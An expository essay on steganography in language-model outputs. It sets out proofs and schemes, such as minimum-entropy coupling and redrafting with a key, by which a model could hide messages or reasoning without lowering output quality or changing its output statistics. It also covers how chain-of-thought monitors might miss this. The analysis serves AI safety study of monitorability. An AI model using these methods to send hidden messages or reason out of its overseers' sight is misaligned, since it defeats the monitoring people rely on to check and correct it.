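# Whether hiding information in model outputs must cost task quality

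## The question, and what hiding could cost

Steganography is hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content so that an observer does not know it is there. Cryptography scrambles a message but does not hide that it exists. Steganography is ancient, and *On the Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) retells a story from Herodotus in which the Greeks learned of Xerxes' hostile plans from a message hidden under the wax of a writing tablet. Specialists call text with nothing hidden in it covertext, and text that carries a hidden message stegotext.

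Large language models can produce stegotext too. A model can hide information in the wording of a recipe or a bug report, where another model, or the same model at a later step, can pick it up. A common intuition is that hiding information must make the recipe or bug report worse. If so, a monitor (a person or program that checks the output for hidden content) could look for a drop in quality on the cover task, the visible task the output should perform, instead of searching for the message.

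### Why hiding seems to need a sacrifice

A reasonable argument holds that hiding information in a model's outputs must lower task quality. Developers train a model until its answers score as high as they can get them. Hiding a message restricts the model to answers that encode it, and the best answer overall will usually not be among them. Each further bit of message roughly halves the number of usable answers, so a ten-bit message leaves about one in a thousand. The better the training, the less room there should be to hide a message without lowering the score.

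An older version of this argument concerns file compression. Anderson and Petitcolas point out that the parts of a picture or recording that a sender can safely alter are redundant by definition, so an efficient compressor would remove them. They therefore did not expect to find hidden channels of high capacity. But they also noticed that a perfect compressor would reverse this conclusion. If every string of bits decompressed into an acceptable audio recording, a sender could feed an encrypted message into the decompressor and get an acceptable recording out. They concluded, without offering a rigorous proof, that with efficient compression hiding will usually be "either trivial or impossible", depending on the context. This is relevant to language models because they predict what comes next in a text, and a text compressor needs good predictions of this kind.

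Restricting a model's choice of answers to hide information lowers quality only if it rules out every one of the best answers, and there may be several. "The meeting is on Tuesday at noon" and "The meeting is at noon on Tuesday" serve a reader equally well. A model that writes the first to signal 0 and the second to signal 1 sends one bit without lowering quality. An answer made of ten sentences, each with two equally good forms, has 1,024 equally good versions, enough to carry ten bits. Training on the score doesn't favor removing these ties, because they make no difference to the score.

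Anderson and Petitcolas call such sets of interchangeable messages equivalence classes, and they found them outside language too. A cartographer drawing a small map from a large one makes many arbitrary decisions about which bends of a coastline to keep. Programmers choose the order in which code saves its registers, and IBM used that order in court as evidence against companies that had copied its software.

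How many real ties, or equally good wordings, ordinary prose contains is open to dispute. An online forum post, *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, lists "I'm hungry", "My stomach is grumbling" and "I could use a snack" as ways of conveying roughly the same thing. One commenter objected that such differences do matter to people, who read mood and character into them. That objection to the example is fair, but it only means there are fewer ties. A single tie is enough to refute the universal claim that hiding information must lower quality. Quality must still fall once a message needs more bits than the ties can supply.

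### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, presented the standard setting for these questions in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters but reads every one and passes on only those that look innocent, so the prisoners have to hide their plans in letters about something else. When the setting is applied to language models, the sender is a model, the receiver is another model or a later step of the same one, and the monitor is the warden.

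According to Anderson and Petitcolas, the story was a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors were to report some facts, such as the number of missiles, but not others, such as their location. Each side needed to know how much hidden information the other's equipment could send out.

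By convention, the warden knows the hiding method, and the prisoners' safety depends entirely on a secret key they share. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) still uses this setup, in which the sender's procedure takes the shared key, the secret message and the conversation history, and returns the stegotext.

Simmons's own solution hides a message without changing the visible one. In the treaty setting, the monitor decrypts every transmission with a key and checks that the result is the expected message. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a cipher with two secret encryption keys where the monitor believes there is one. Whichever key the sender uses, the transmission decrypts to the same correct message, so it passes the monitor's check. The sender uses the first key to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. The receiver encrypts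 the decrypted message again with both keys and reads the bit by seeing which result matches the transmission.

Hiding that bit weakened the transmission's protection against forgery, though, because each hidden bit uses up one of the extra bits that provide it. Simmons then found that digital signatures could carry hidden messages without using up this protection. Two signature schemes of the day sent about three bits for every bit of message: one for the message, one for protection against forgery, and one that did nothing. A hidden message as long as the visible one fits into the unused third. To read it, however, the receiver needs the secret number the sender signs with, and anyone who has that number can forge the sender's signature, so the sender has to trust the receiver. The visible message stays intact in both designs.

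### Where a language model has room to hide

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has about 100,000 tokens, according to *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025). The program then uses a random number to pick a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model's output distribution is the resulting set of probabilities for all possible outputs to a given prompt.

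Entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is, in bits. A token with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, and entropy is the average surprise. Suppose four tokens could come next, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, so the entropy is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

If one token has a probability of 99 percent and another has the remaining 1 percent, as after "The capital of France is", the entropy is only about 0.08 bits. That leaves almost no room for a hidden message.

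A sender who keeps to the four probabilities above can convey at most their entropy, which is 1.75 bits per choice on average. Using all four tokens equally often would raise this to 2 bits, but the two rare tokens would then appear twice as often as they should and the most common one half as often. Readers might find the text just as good, but someone who counted tokens would notice the difference.

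A model that writes text from scratch has an advantage over a sender who hides a message in an existing picture. When the sender adds random-looking bits to the picture, the entropies add up, as Anderson and Petitcolas explain, so the sender must either add very little or first remove some of the picture's own noise. A language model already needs random numbers to generate text, and the message can replace those numbers without adding entropy.

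### Three different prices

The word "cost" can mean at least three things: worse output, a detectable change in the output's statistics, or an extra resource the hider needs, such as computation, training, knowledge or a shared secret. People arguing about whether hiding is costly often switch between these meanings, but each kind of cost can occur without the other two.

Hiding information can make the output worse. Suppose a town gets rain on half of all days, in no pattern, and its forecaster spends a month reading out a random password bit by bit instead of forecasting, announcing "rain" for 1 and "dry" for 0. This is less work than forecasting and needs no extra resources apart from an agreement that "rain" stands for 1, which every hidden message needs in some form. The announcements have the same statistics as before, but they are wrong half the time, as anyone who looks out of the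 window will soon notice. In this case the common intuition that hiding information lowers quality is right, and checking the forecasts against the weather reveals a problem that studying the text alone would miss.

The example works only because the forecaster has weather data that the monitor lacks. If hiding information leaves the probability of every output unchanged, given all the information the sender has, average quality cannot fall, because each answer occurs just as often as before in the same circumstances.

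Suppose a model normally uses "My stomach is grumbling" and "I could use a snack" equally often, and signals "yes" by using the first phrase all day. The phrases are equally good and the trick needs almost no computation. But the model would normally use the first phrase twenty times in a row only about once in a million times. KL divergence, the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another, is zero only when the two are identical. A training penalty on KL divergence from the original model would therefore apply to this trick, whatever a human reader thinks of the difference between the phrases. A commenter used this example to show that no wording avoids the penalty, in reply to the forum post, which had suggested that the penalty would push hidden information into wordings where it does not apply.

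The post's author accepted the point but replied that training a model to do its task better also shifts its output distribution, so the part due to hiding may not stand out. The commenter proposed looking separately at punctuation and synonyms, which better task performance should change little. Neither had data. Their exchange does show that a statistical change may not be detectable, since detection needs a reference for what normal output looks like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that no one has such a reference for a model's reasoning. To collect samples of innocent reasoning, one would first have to know which samples are innocent. Odd wording is not a reliable sign of hiding either, because strange text can be a harmless by-product of training and text with a hidden message can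 look entirely normal.

Hiding information can require extra resources without reducing quality. Anderson and Petitcolas imagine a writer whose word processor uses a secret key to compute one bit from each finished sentence, and beeps if that bit doesn't match the next one in the hidden message. It beeps at about every other sentence, and the writer rewrites the sentence until it stops, which takes two drafts per sentence on average. If the later drafts are as good and as natural as the first ones, a reader will notice no loss of quality and a statistician will find nothing unusual. The writer has only had to do more work and share a key. Under ideal conditions, a sender can even leave the output distribution unchanged, which cryptographers call perfect security.

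### Passing a message and thinking in secret

So far the sender has always had the message ready. A model might instead need to work out an answer in its output, and that working is harder to hide. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) separates three abilities, and one of its test tasks, a shell game, makes the differences easy to see. A ball starts under one of five cups, a series of moves rearranges the cups, and the model must state where the ball ends up.

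In hidden messaging, the prompt already lists the ball's positions, and the model only has to record them, for example in the formatting of an answer to an unrelated question. In encoded reasoning, the model works out each position itself and writes it down as a word with no apparent meaning. A reader can't follow the reasoning but can immediately tell that the text is odd. Steganographic reasoning combines the two tasks. The model must work out the positions step by step, hide each one in the formatting of an innocent-looking answer to an unrelated question, and use each hidden position to compute the next.

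The shell game suits this purpose because, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a model can follow only a limited number of moves internally and has to write down its working for long games. A model may solve easier puzzles internally and then only record the results, which is messaging again.

The possible loss of task quality therefore differs among the three abilities. Encoded reasoning has no cover task whose quality could suffer. Hidden messaging needs only enough interchangeable wordings. Steganographic reasoning also needs the skill to compute with those wordings, and Schulz and colleagues found it much harder for models to learn than either of the others. Anwar and colleagues use "encoded" and "steganographic" reasoning as synonyms, so a result under either name may not concern the ability a reader expects.

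The distinction matters because AI developers check for safety by reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended the practice as a way to spot an intent to misbehave, but warned that it may be fragile. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls the ability to monitor models a core pillar of the company's safety cases, its structured arguments that a system is safe. Schulz and colleagues spell out one such argument: if a harmful task requires long written reasoning, and no such reasoning appears in the text, then the model is not carrying out the task. The argument fails if the reasoning is there in disguise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports no evidence of such disguised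 reasoning, although the model's chain of thought is less useful to monitors than its predecessor's. Good visible work would be further evidence that a model is not hiding reasoning, but only if disguise always made that work worse. Otherwise, the argument has to rest on how hard the disguise is to learn or to carry out.

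## Proofs that a message can leave the output distribution unchanged

Mathematicians have proved that a sender who already has a message can hide it without making the visible output any worse. The proofs build on a model of steganography that the cryptographer Christian Cachin presented in 1998. The model uses a formula to define what it means for a hidden message to go unnoticed.

### Cachin's model

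*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000), an expanded version of the 1998 paper, treats the monitor's job as a statistical test. The monitor reads a text and must decide whether it is covertext or stegotext. It knows the hiding method and how probable every possible text is in each case.

Write C(t) for the probability of a text t as covertext and S(t) for its probability as stegotext. The KL divergence between the two distributions is

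D(C‖S) = Σ C(t) × log₂( C(t) / S(t) ),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. Each logarithm measures how strongly a text points to an innocent sender, and the formula averages this evidence over the texts an innocent sender writes. A scheme is perfectly secure if the divergence is zero, which happens only if C and S are identical.

For the earlier sender who used four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 equally often, and so sent 2 bits per token instead of 1.75, the divergence is

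1/2 × log₂ 2 + 1/4 × log₂ 1 + 1/8 × log₂ 1/2 + 1/8 × log₂ 1/2 = 0.25 bits,

which is exactly the quarter of a bit that the sender gained. According to a bound in Cachin's paper, a monitor that never accuses an innocent sender must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of stegotexts, or 84 percent for a single one of these tokens. But divergence adds up over independent tokens. If the monitor tolerates some fixed rate of false accusations, its best achievable miss rate in the long run halves with about every four further tokens. Only a divergence of exactly zero keeps the monitor guessing however much it reads.

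For long texts, Cachin also allowed a weaker standard that divides the divergence by the length of the text. Wang and Moulin objected in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that the divergence per symbol can shrink to zero while the total keeps growing, in which case the monitor eventually makes almost no mistakes. The proofs below meet the strict standard, which requires the total divergence to be zero.

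A scheme can do almost no visible damage and still fail Cachin's test. In one of his examples, every covertext is a random string of bits with an even number of 1s. The sender overwrites the first bit with an encrypted message bit, then sets the last bit so that the number of 1s is odd. At most two bits change, however long the string is, but a monitor that counts the 1s catches the sender every time. The divergence is infinite because no covertext can occur as stegotext. Good quality therefore doesn't imply security. Security does imply good quality, though, and this is the implication that matters for the intuition that hiding information must reduce quality.

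Cachin also accounts for outside events, such as the weather or a news report, that everyone knows about and that affect what an innocent prisoner would write, by comparing covertext and stegotext given those events. For a language model, the prompt plays this role, so the comparison is between outputs for the same prompt. Zero divergence remains a standard definition of perfect security for language models, as in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026).

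### How a key turns any message into coin flips

Real messages are not random. If a sender mostly reports "no", and "no" always produces the same wording, that wording will appear too often. Encrypting the message before hiding it solves this problem by making it look random.

The sender and the receiver share a key, a string of fair coin flips as long as the message. The sender compares the message with the key bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, an operation called XOR. The message 1101 and the key 0111 give the ciphertext 1010. The receiver XORs 1010 with 0111 to recover 1101.

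In a one-time pad, each possible ciphertext for a given message comes from exactly one key. All keys are equally likely, so all ciphertexts are too, even if the sender sends the same message every day. The ciphertext is therefore perfectly secure stegotext if innocent senders also exchange random bits, but Cachin concedes that no warden would let prisoners do that.

The pair must agree on the key in advance and use each bit only once. An ordinary cipher can stretch a short key into a long stream that looks random to any efficient test, but a scheme that relies on one is secure only against monitors with limited computing power. Reusing a key is also a problem for watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify a text as a model's work. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) proves that no detectable watermark can preserve a model's output distribution if someone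 repeats the same prompt under one fixed key.

### Perfect security requires a coupling

The sender now has a uniformly random ciphertext and must turn it into text. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which ways of doing this are perfectly secure.

Suppose a model opens an email with "Hello" half the time and with "Hi" and "Hey" a quarter of the time each. The ciphertext has two bits, so 00, 01, 10 and 11 each have probability 1/4. The sender writes "Hello" for 00 and 01, "Hi" for 10 and "Hey" for 11. This table gives the probability of each combination:

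| Ciphertext | Hello | Hi | Hey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The row totals are the probabilities of the ciphertexts, and the column totals are the model's own probabilities for the three openings. A coupling of the two distributions is any table with these row and column totals. Every coupling gives a hiding scheme, in which the sender finds the ciphertext's row and draws each output with probability proportional to its entry in that row.

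Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if a coupling induces it.

Any perfectly secure scheme defines a coupling of the ciphertext distribution and the model's output distribution. The coupling is a table whose entry for ciphertext x and output s is the probability of x multiplied by the probability that the scheme turns x into s. Each row adds up to the probability of its ciphertext, because the scheme always produces some output. Each column adds up to the overall probability that the scheme produces that column's output, which equals the model's own probability because the scheme is perfectly secure.

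Any coupling induces a perfectly secure scheme. The overall probability of an output under this scheme is its column total, which in a coupling equals the model's own probability, so stegotext has the same distribution as covertext.

The theorem shows that every perfectly secure scheme belongs to this family, but a scheme in the family can be perfectly secure and still carry no message. For example, if the sender fills each cell with the product of its row and column totals, the result is a valid coupling in which the output is independent of the ciphertext.

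### How much a coupling can carry

Write X for the ciphertext, S for the output and H for entropy. The mutual information I(X;S) is the number of bits by which seeing the output reduces the receiver's uncertainty about the ciphertext, on average. It satisfies

I(X;S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X,S),

where H(X,S) is the joint entropy, the entropy of the whole table. The length of the ciphertext fixes H(X). Perfect security fixes H(S), because the output must have the model's own distribution and therefore its entropy. Only the joint entropy is left to vary, so a perfectly secure scheme carries the most information if and only if its coupling has the lowest joint entropy. This is the other theorem in the paper, and those two sentences about fixed entropies are essentially its whole proof. Kovačević, Stanojević and Šenk (2013), in *On the Entropy of Couplings*, had introduced the name minimum-entropy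 coupling and pointed out that such a coupling makes two variables as dependent on each other as possible.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues state this result for the message itself, which is correct for a receiver who has the key. For anyone without the key, the output is independent of the message, so a monitor that knew a message was hidden would still learn nothing about its content from the output.

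In the email example, H(X) is 2 bits and H(S) is 1.5 bits. The table has four equal entries of 1/4, so the joint entropy is 2 bits, and the scheme carries

2 + 1.5 − 2 = 1.5 bits.

That is the full entropy of the opening. Counting the ciphertext bits the receiver learns gives the same figure. "Hello" reveals only the first bit, while "Hi" and "Hey" reveal both, for an average of 1.5 bits.

No perfectly secure scheme can carry more information than the entropy of the output, because the joint entropy of a table is never lower than the entropy of its rows. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) explains that for text, the relevant entropy is that of the visible string. Different token sequences can spell the same words, and a receiver who sees only the words can't tell them apart. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*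 (2026) describes a scheme whose capacity is close to the entropy limit, but notes that the next-token probabilities of large models are often highly peaked, so many tokens carry little hidden information.

The probabilities don't always fit as neatly as in the email's opening. Suppose the model signs off with "Thanks" 60 percent of the time and "Cheers" 40 percent of the time, and the ciphertext is a single bit. Assigning 0 to "Thanks" and 1 to "Cheers" would make both equally common. The best coupling instead always writes "Thanks" for 0, and for 1 writes "Cheers" four times out of five and "Thanks" once. Its entries are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, with a joint entropy of

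0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.4 × 1.32 = 1.36 bits.

The entropy of the sign-off is 0.97 bits, so the scheme carries 1 + 0.97 − 1.36 = 0.61 bits. A receiver who reads "Cheers" knows that the bit is 1, but if the sign-off is "Thanks", there is a five in six chance that the bit is 0.

No other coupling has a lower joint entropy. Once the sender chooses one entry of a two-by-two table, the row and column totals determine the rest. The joint entropy is lowest when the chosen entry is as large or as small as those totals allow, and both extremes give the same three numbers.

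A longer ciphertext recovers most of the missing third of a bit. With two bits there are four possible ciphertexts, and only one has to be split between "Thanks" and "Cheers", so the sign-off carries 0.73 bits of information about the ciphertext. With three bits it carries 0.88, and with ten the loss is about a thousandth of a bit. The receiver needs further outputs to learn the rest of the ciphertext. The sender has to do more computation, because a ten-bit ciphertext requires a table of 1,024 rows instead of two.

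Cachin's own scheme for sending one bit allows the output statistics to change instead. The sender divides all possible outputs into two groups with probabilities as equal as possible, and the encrypted bit determines which group the output comes from. In the sign-off example, this is the simple rule that makes "Thanks" and "Cheers" equally common. Each email carries a full bit, at a divergence of about 0.03 bits per email. A monitor would eventually detect the change, but only after dozens of emails.

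### Why the average quality stays the same

Let q be any score that depends only on the prompt and the output. It could be a reader's rating or the number of tests that a program passes. For a given prompt, the average score is

Σ S(t) × q(t),

summed over all outputs t. Under perfect security, S(t) equals the model's ordinary probability C(t) for every output, so each term in the sum is the same with and without a hidden message. The average cannot change, whatever q is.

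The argument applies to the whole distribution of quality scores, not just the average. Cachin uses a standard lemma that processing two sets of texts in the same way cannot increase the divergence between them. Scoring is a kind of processing, so if the texts have zero divergence, their scores do too, and the shares of terrible and excellent outputs stay the same. When the divergence is small but not zero, the lemma also limits what a monitor can gain from looking for a drop in quality, because scores that depend only on the prompt and the output can't reveal more than the texts themselves.

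Suppose readers rate "Hello" 10, "Hi" 8 and "Hey" 4, so the model's average is 8. A sender with the ciphertext 11 must write "Hey" and scores 4 on that email. But the ciphertext is 11 a quarter of the time, and the model would have written "Hey" that often without a hidden message. The message therefore affects when "Hey" appears but not how often. If each email uses a fresh key, even a sender who always hides the same message writes "Hey" no more than a quarter of the time.

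Changing the probabilities can lower quality, as the sign-off example shows. If readers rate "Thanks" 10 and "Cheers" 5, the model's average rating is 8. The coupling keeps the average at 8 and carries 0.61 bits, whereas Cachin's scheme carries a full bit but lowers the average to 7.5. The sender can therefore choose whether to give up capacity or quality.

Perfectly secure hiding preserves the quality of a model's ordinary sampling. The argument that hiding must lower quality is mistaken because it compares the output with the best answer, and a model that samples its outputs often gives some other answer even when it hides nothing. A model that always gives its single best answer has an output entropy of zero, so a perfectly secure scheme can't hide anything in its outputs. If training narrows the choice of answers, the scheme's capacity falls, but its output quality stays the same as the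 trained model's.

It also matters that the score depends only on the prompt and the output. This condition fails for the forecaster who reads out a password, because that score also depends on the weather. To protect it, the scheme would also have to preserve the output probabilities given the forecaster's weather data. On a day when the data make rain certain, the forecast would have to be rain, so it couldn't carry a message.

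Watermarking researchers use the same reasoning. *Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) proves that a suitable watermark leaves the output probabilities unchanged, and concludes that it cannot affect how well the text performs.

*Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2021) tested couplings on two tasks with unambiguous scores, the video game Pong and Cartpole, in which the player balances a pole on a moving cart. The method trains a player to score well while keeping its moves as unpredictable as possible, then uses a coupling to select moves that encode a message. The players transmitted black-and-white images without error and still achieved the maximum score or close to it.

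The coupling cannot lower the expected score, because it leaves the probability of each move unchanged. Any loss must come from the training, since a player that keeps its moves unpredictable may have to give up some good ones. In these two games, the players could evidently vary their moves enough without lowering their scores. They would have much less room to do so in tasks where only one move is ever right.

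### Fixed covers and unknown sources

Wang and Moulin studied the harder case of a sender who hides a message in an existing cover, such as a photograph. Their covers consist of independent symbols drawn from the same distribution. The sender may alter a cover only up to a set limit, and the altered version, called the stegotext, must have exactly the same distribution as the covers.

If the warden reads the stegotext but doesn't alter it, the capacity per symbol is the highest value of H(S|C) that these rules allow, where H(S|C) is the uncertainty about the stegotext that remains given the cover. The message can supply the randomness behind that uncertainty, just as it can replace the random numbers used to sample from a language model. If the sender may change the cover without limit, the capacity becomes H(S), the full entropy of the output.

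Wang and Moulin also proved that requiring perfect security doesn't reduce the sender's capacity if all symbols are equally common and the damage from changing one symbol into another depends only on the distance between them when the symbols are arranged in a circle.

Their example is a cover made of fair coin flips. A sender who may change up to 10 percent of the bits can hide 0.47 bits per symbol, whether or not perfect security is required. The requirement doesn't reduce capacity because the best method makes changes that look like random noise, and randomly changing some fair coin flips still leaves fair coin flips. To hide more than this, the sender has to change more bits, which damages the cover more.

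Perfect security reduces capacity when the symbols are not equally common. Suppose one in ten of the cover's bits is a 1. Flipping each bit with a probability of 10 percent would again hide 0.47 bits per symbol, but it would raise the share of 1s from 10 to 18 percent. To keep the share at 10 percent, the sender has to turn as many 1s into 0s as 0s into 1s. Wang and Moulin's formula then gives a capacity of about 0.38 bits per symbol, with no more damage to the cover than before.

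Their general construction also needs a very long key. It starts from a code that preserves the number of times each symbol occurs, then uses the key to shuffle the symbols. For independent symbols, every ordering of the same symbols is equally likely, so a random shuffle hides all traces of the code. Choosing a random ordering of 1,000 symbols takes about 8.5 bits of key per symbol, many times more than the number of message bits the sender hides per symbol in the coin-flip example.

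Ryabko and Ryabko (2011), in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, used the equal likelihood of orderings in another way, and their sender does not need to know how common each symbol is. The sender takes symbols from an innocent source in pairs. If the two symbols differ, such as a and b, then ab and ba are equally likely, and the sender transmits ab for 0 and ba for 1. If they are identical, the sender transmits the pair unchanged, and it carries none of the message.

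In a long series of the email's sign-offs, 48 percent of pairs would consist of one "Thanks" and one "Cheers", so this method would carry 0.24 bits per email. Longer blocks carry more bits per email because they have many more orderings. Ryabko and Ryabko proved that each block falls less than two bits short of the limit set by its number of orderings, and that the rate approaches the entropy of the source as the blocks grow. They extended the method to sources in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The sender then chooses among sequences that begin and end in the same way and contain each short subsequence the same number of times, because these sequences all have the same probability.

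These schemes need no key if the message already looks like random bits. An observer could then extract the bits but could not tell whether they are a message or noise. A sender with an ordinary message still needs a key to encrypt it.

Ryabko and Ryabko also proved that for some sources, any perfectly secure scheme that hides a fixed fraction of a bit per symbol needs a description that grows exponentially with the output length *n*. Their example is a source that produces only half of all *n*-bit strings, each equally often, with the half chosen at random. The source has high entropy (*n* − 1 bits), but a perfectly secure scheme must never send a string from outside the chosen half. Because that half has no pattern, the scheme's description must in effect contain a large part of the list of allowed strings. They suspected that natural language is a source of this kind, and noted how hard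 it seemed in practice to put a message into a given text without making the text unnatural.

Language models compute the probability of each next token. When the covertext is the model's own output, the sender therefore has the description of its distribution that Ryabko and Ryabko feared would be too large to write down. This doesn't help a sender who must imitate a human writer, because nobody knows that writer's probabilities.

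### Building the coupling one token at a time

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a table for texts of only two tokens would need ten billion columns. Finding the exact minimum-entropy coupling is hard even for tables of moderate size. To hide one full bit, the sender has to divide the possible outputs into two groups, each with a probability of exactly one half. For example, "Hello" could form one group and "Hi" and "Hey" the other. With thousands of outputs, finding such a division may require searching an enormous number of combinations. Kovačević and colleagues used the connection to this division problem to prove that finding a minimum-entropy coupling is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently.

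Good approximations are easy to compute. *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier* (Compton, Katz and colleagues, 2023) analyses a greedy method that takes the largest remaining probability on each side, matches them up to the smaller of the two, subtracts that amount from both, and repeats. For the sign-off, this method finds the best coupling. It pairs 0.5 of "Thanks" with one value of the bit, then the 0.4 of "Cheers" with the other value, and finally the remaining 0.1 of "Thanks" with the rest of that second value.

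To handle whole texts, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues use iterative minimum-entropy coupling, a method that Sokota and colleagues had introduced for their game players. The sender cuts the ciphertext into blocks of, say, ten bits. At the start, the receiver considers all 1,024 values of each block equally likely. For every token, the sender then goes through these steps:

1. Pick the block about which the receiver is still most uncertain.
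2. Compute a low-entropy coupling between the receiver's current probabilities for that block and the model's probabilities for the next token.
3. Go to the row for the block's true value and draw the token from it.
4. Update the receiver's probabilities in the light of that token, using Bayes' rule.

The receiver runs the same model on the same text and repeats every step except sampling the token, so the sender always knows what the receiver has worked out so far. When little uncertainty remains about any block, the receiver takes the most probable value of each and decrypts the result.

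In the email example, a second output can resolve the ambiguity left by the first. After "Hello", the receiver knows that the ciphertext is 00 or 01, with equal probability. If the sender writes another email with the same opening probabilities, the new coupling assigns "Hello" to 00, and "Hi" and "Hey" to 01. The receiver can then identify the ciphertext from the second opening, and "Hello", "Hi" and "Hey" still have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

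At every step, given the tokens so far, the true value of the block follows the receiver's probabilities, because the ciphertext was uniformly random. Because the table is a coupling, averaging over those values gives the next token exactly the model's probabilities. If every token has the right probability given the tokens before it, so does the whole text. Sokota, Sam and colleagues (2024) prove this for a general version of the method in *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions*. On GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found no divergence beyond rounding error.

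The proof holds even if the couplings don't have minimum entropy. An approximately minimum-entropy coupling still has exactly the right row and column totals, so the approximation affects neither security nor average quality. It only reduces capacity, which means the sender needs a longer text for the same message.

*Minimum-Entropy Couplings and their Applications* (2019) gives a fast algorithm for finding a coupling whose joint entropy is at most one bit above the minimum, so it carries at most one bit less of the message than the best coupling. That is a small loss for an output with twenty bits of entropy, but for a single token with less than one bit, the bound doesn't guarantee that the token carries any of the message. Compton and colleagues lowered the bound for the greedy method to about 0.53 bits. For the sign-off, where the best coupling carries 0.61 bits, this guarantees only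 0.08 bits, although the greedy method does find the best coupling there.

Compton (2025) proved in *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* that a polynomial-time algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the minimum entropy, but the exponent in its running-time bound is so large that the result is mainly of theoretical interest. All these guarantees apply to a single coupling. For the chain of couplings that produces a whole text, the proofs show that the output distribution is exactly right, but the evidence for high capacity comes from experience with the method.

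## What the proofs assume, and the cost when an assumption fails

The coupling proofs assume that the sender knows the exact probability of every next token and shares a secret key with the receiver, and that the monitor only reads the output. When one of these assumptions fails, the usual result is extra work, an unreadable message or a detectable change in the output's statistics. Lower output quality is less common, and the loss can be too small to measure.

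### Senders who can only draw samples

Hopper, von Ahn and Langford's *Provably Secure Steganography* describes a scheme for senders who can produce another draft but can't say how probable each draft was, such as a person writing emails. The sender draws a document, which may be an email, a sentence or a single token, and uses a secret key to compute a bit from it. If that bit matches the message bit, the sender sends the document. Otherwise the sender draws a second document and sends it, whatever its bit. Anderson and Petitcolas's beeping word processor also uses a secret key to compute a bit from each sentence, but it doesn't stop at the second draft.

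This procedure leaves every probability unchanged. Take an email that the sender would normally write with probability *p*. The sender writes it as the first draft and keeps it with probability *p*/2, because its key bit matches half the time. The sender rejects the first draft with probability 1/2 and then writes this email as the second draft with probability *p*, which adds another *p*/2. The total is *p*, as before. But the receiver reads the right bit only about three times in four, so the sender must add redundancy. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) calculates that reliable delivery takes at least five documents for each message bit.

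To hide *w* bits in one document, the sender can keep drawing documents until one has a *w*-bit key value that matches the message, which takes about 2^*w* draws. Dedić and colleagues proved that no scheme can do much better if the sender knows only the source's entropy and can only draw samples from the source. Under those conditions, a scheme that is close to perfectly secure and reliable needs at least 2^*w*/(2e) draws per document on average, where e is about 2.718.

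| Hidden bits per document | Lower bound on draws | Draws until a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 10 | 188 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 193,000 | about 1,049,000 |

For one bit, the lower bound is no restriction, since the sender has to draw at least one document anyway.

The proof starts with a sender who sends only documents drawn from the source. The receiver's decoding rule turns each document into one message, so *N* draws can supply documents for at most *N* of the 2^*w* possible messages. The chance that the intended message is among them is at most *N*/2^*w*, so *N* has to be a sizeable fraction of 2^*w*. A sender with a long message can spread the draws unevenly over many documents, but Dedić and colleagues count the possible ways of doing so and show that this saves at most a factor of about e.

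A sender might try to save draws by inventing a document. To rule this out, the proof uses a source much like Ryabko and Ryabko's. If the source produces only a random half of all possible strings, the sender can't tell from samples which other strings belong to that half. An invented string therefore has at best an even chance of being one the source could produce, and a monitor that can check will catch the sender about half the time. The monitor can do this without storing a huge list, because a short seed can generate a selection that looks random to the sender.

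The number of drafts needed grows exponentially with the number of bits hidden in each separately drafted piece of text, not with the length of the whole message. Hiding twenty bits in a single email by redrafting the whole email takes about a million drafts. If the email has twenty sentences and the sender hides one bit in each, about forty sentence drafts are enough, provided that each sentence has many plausible alternatives. The extra drafts are the only drawback in both cases.

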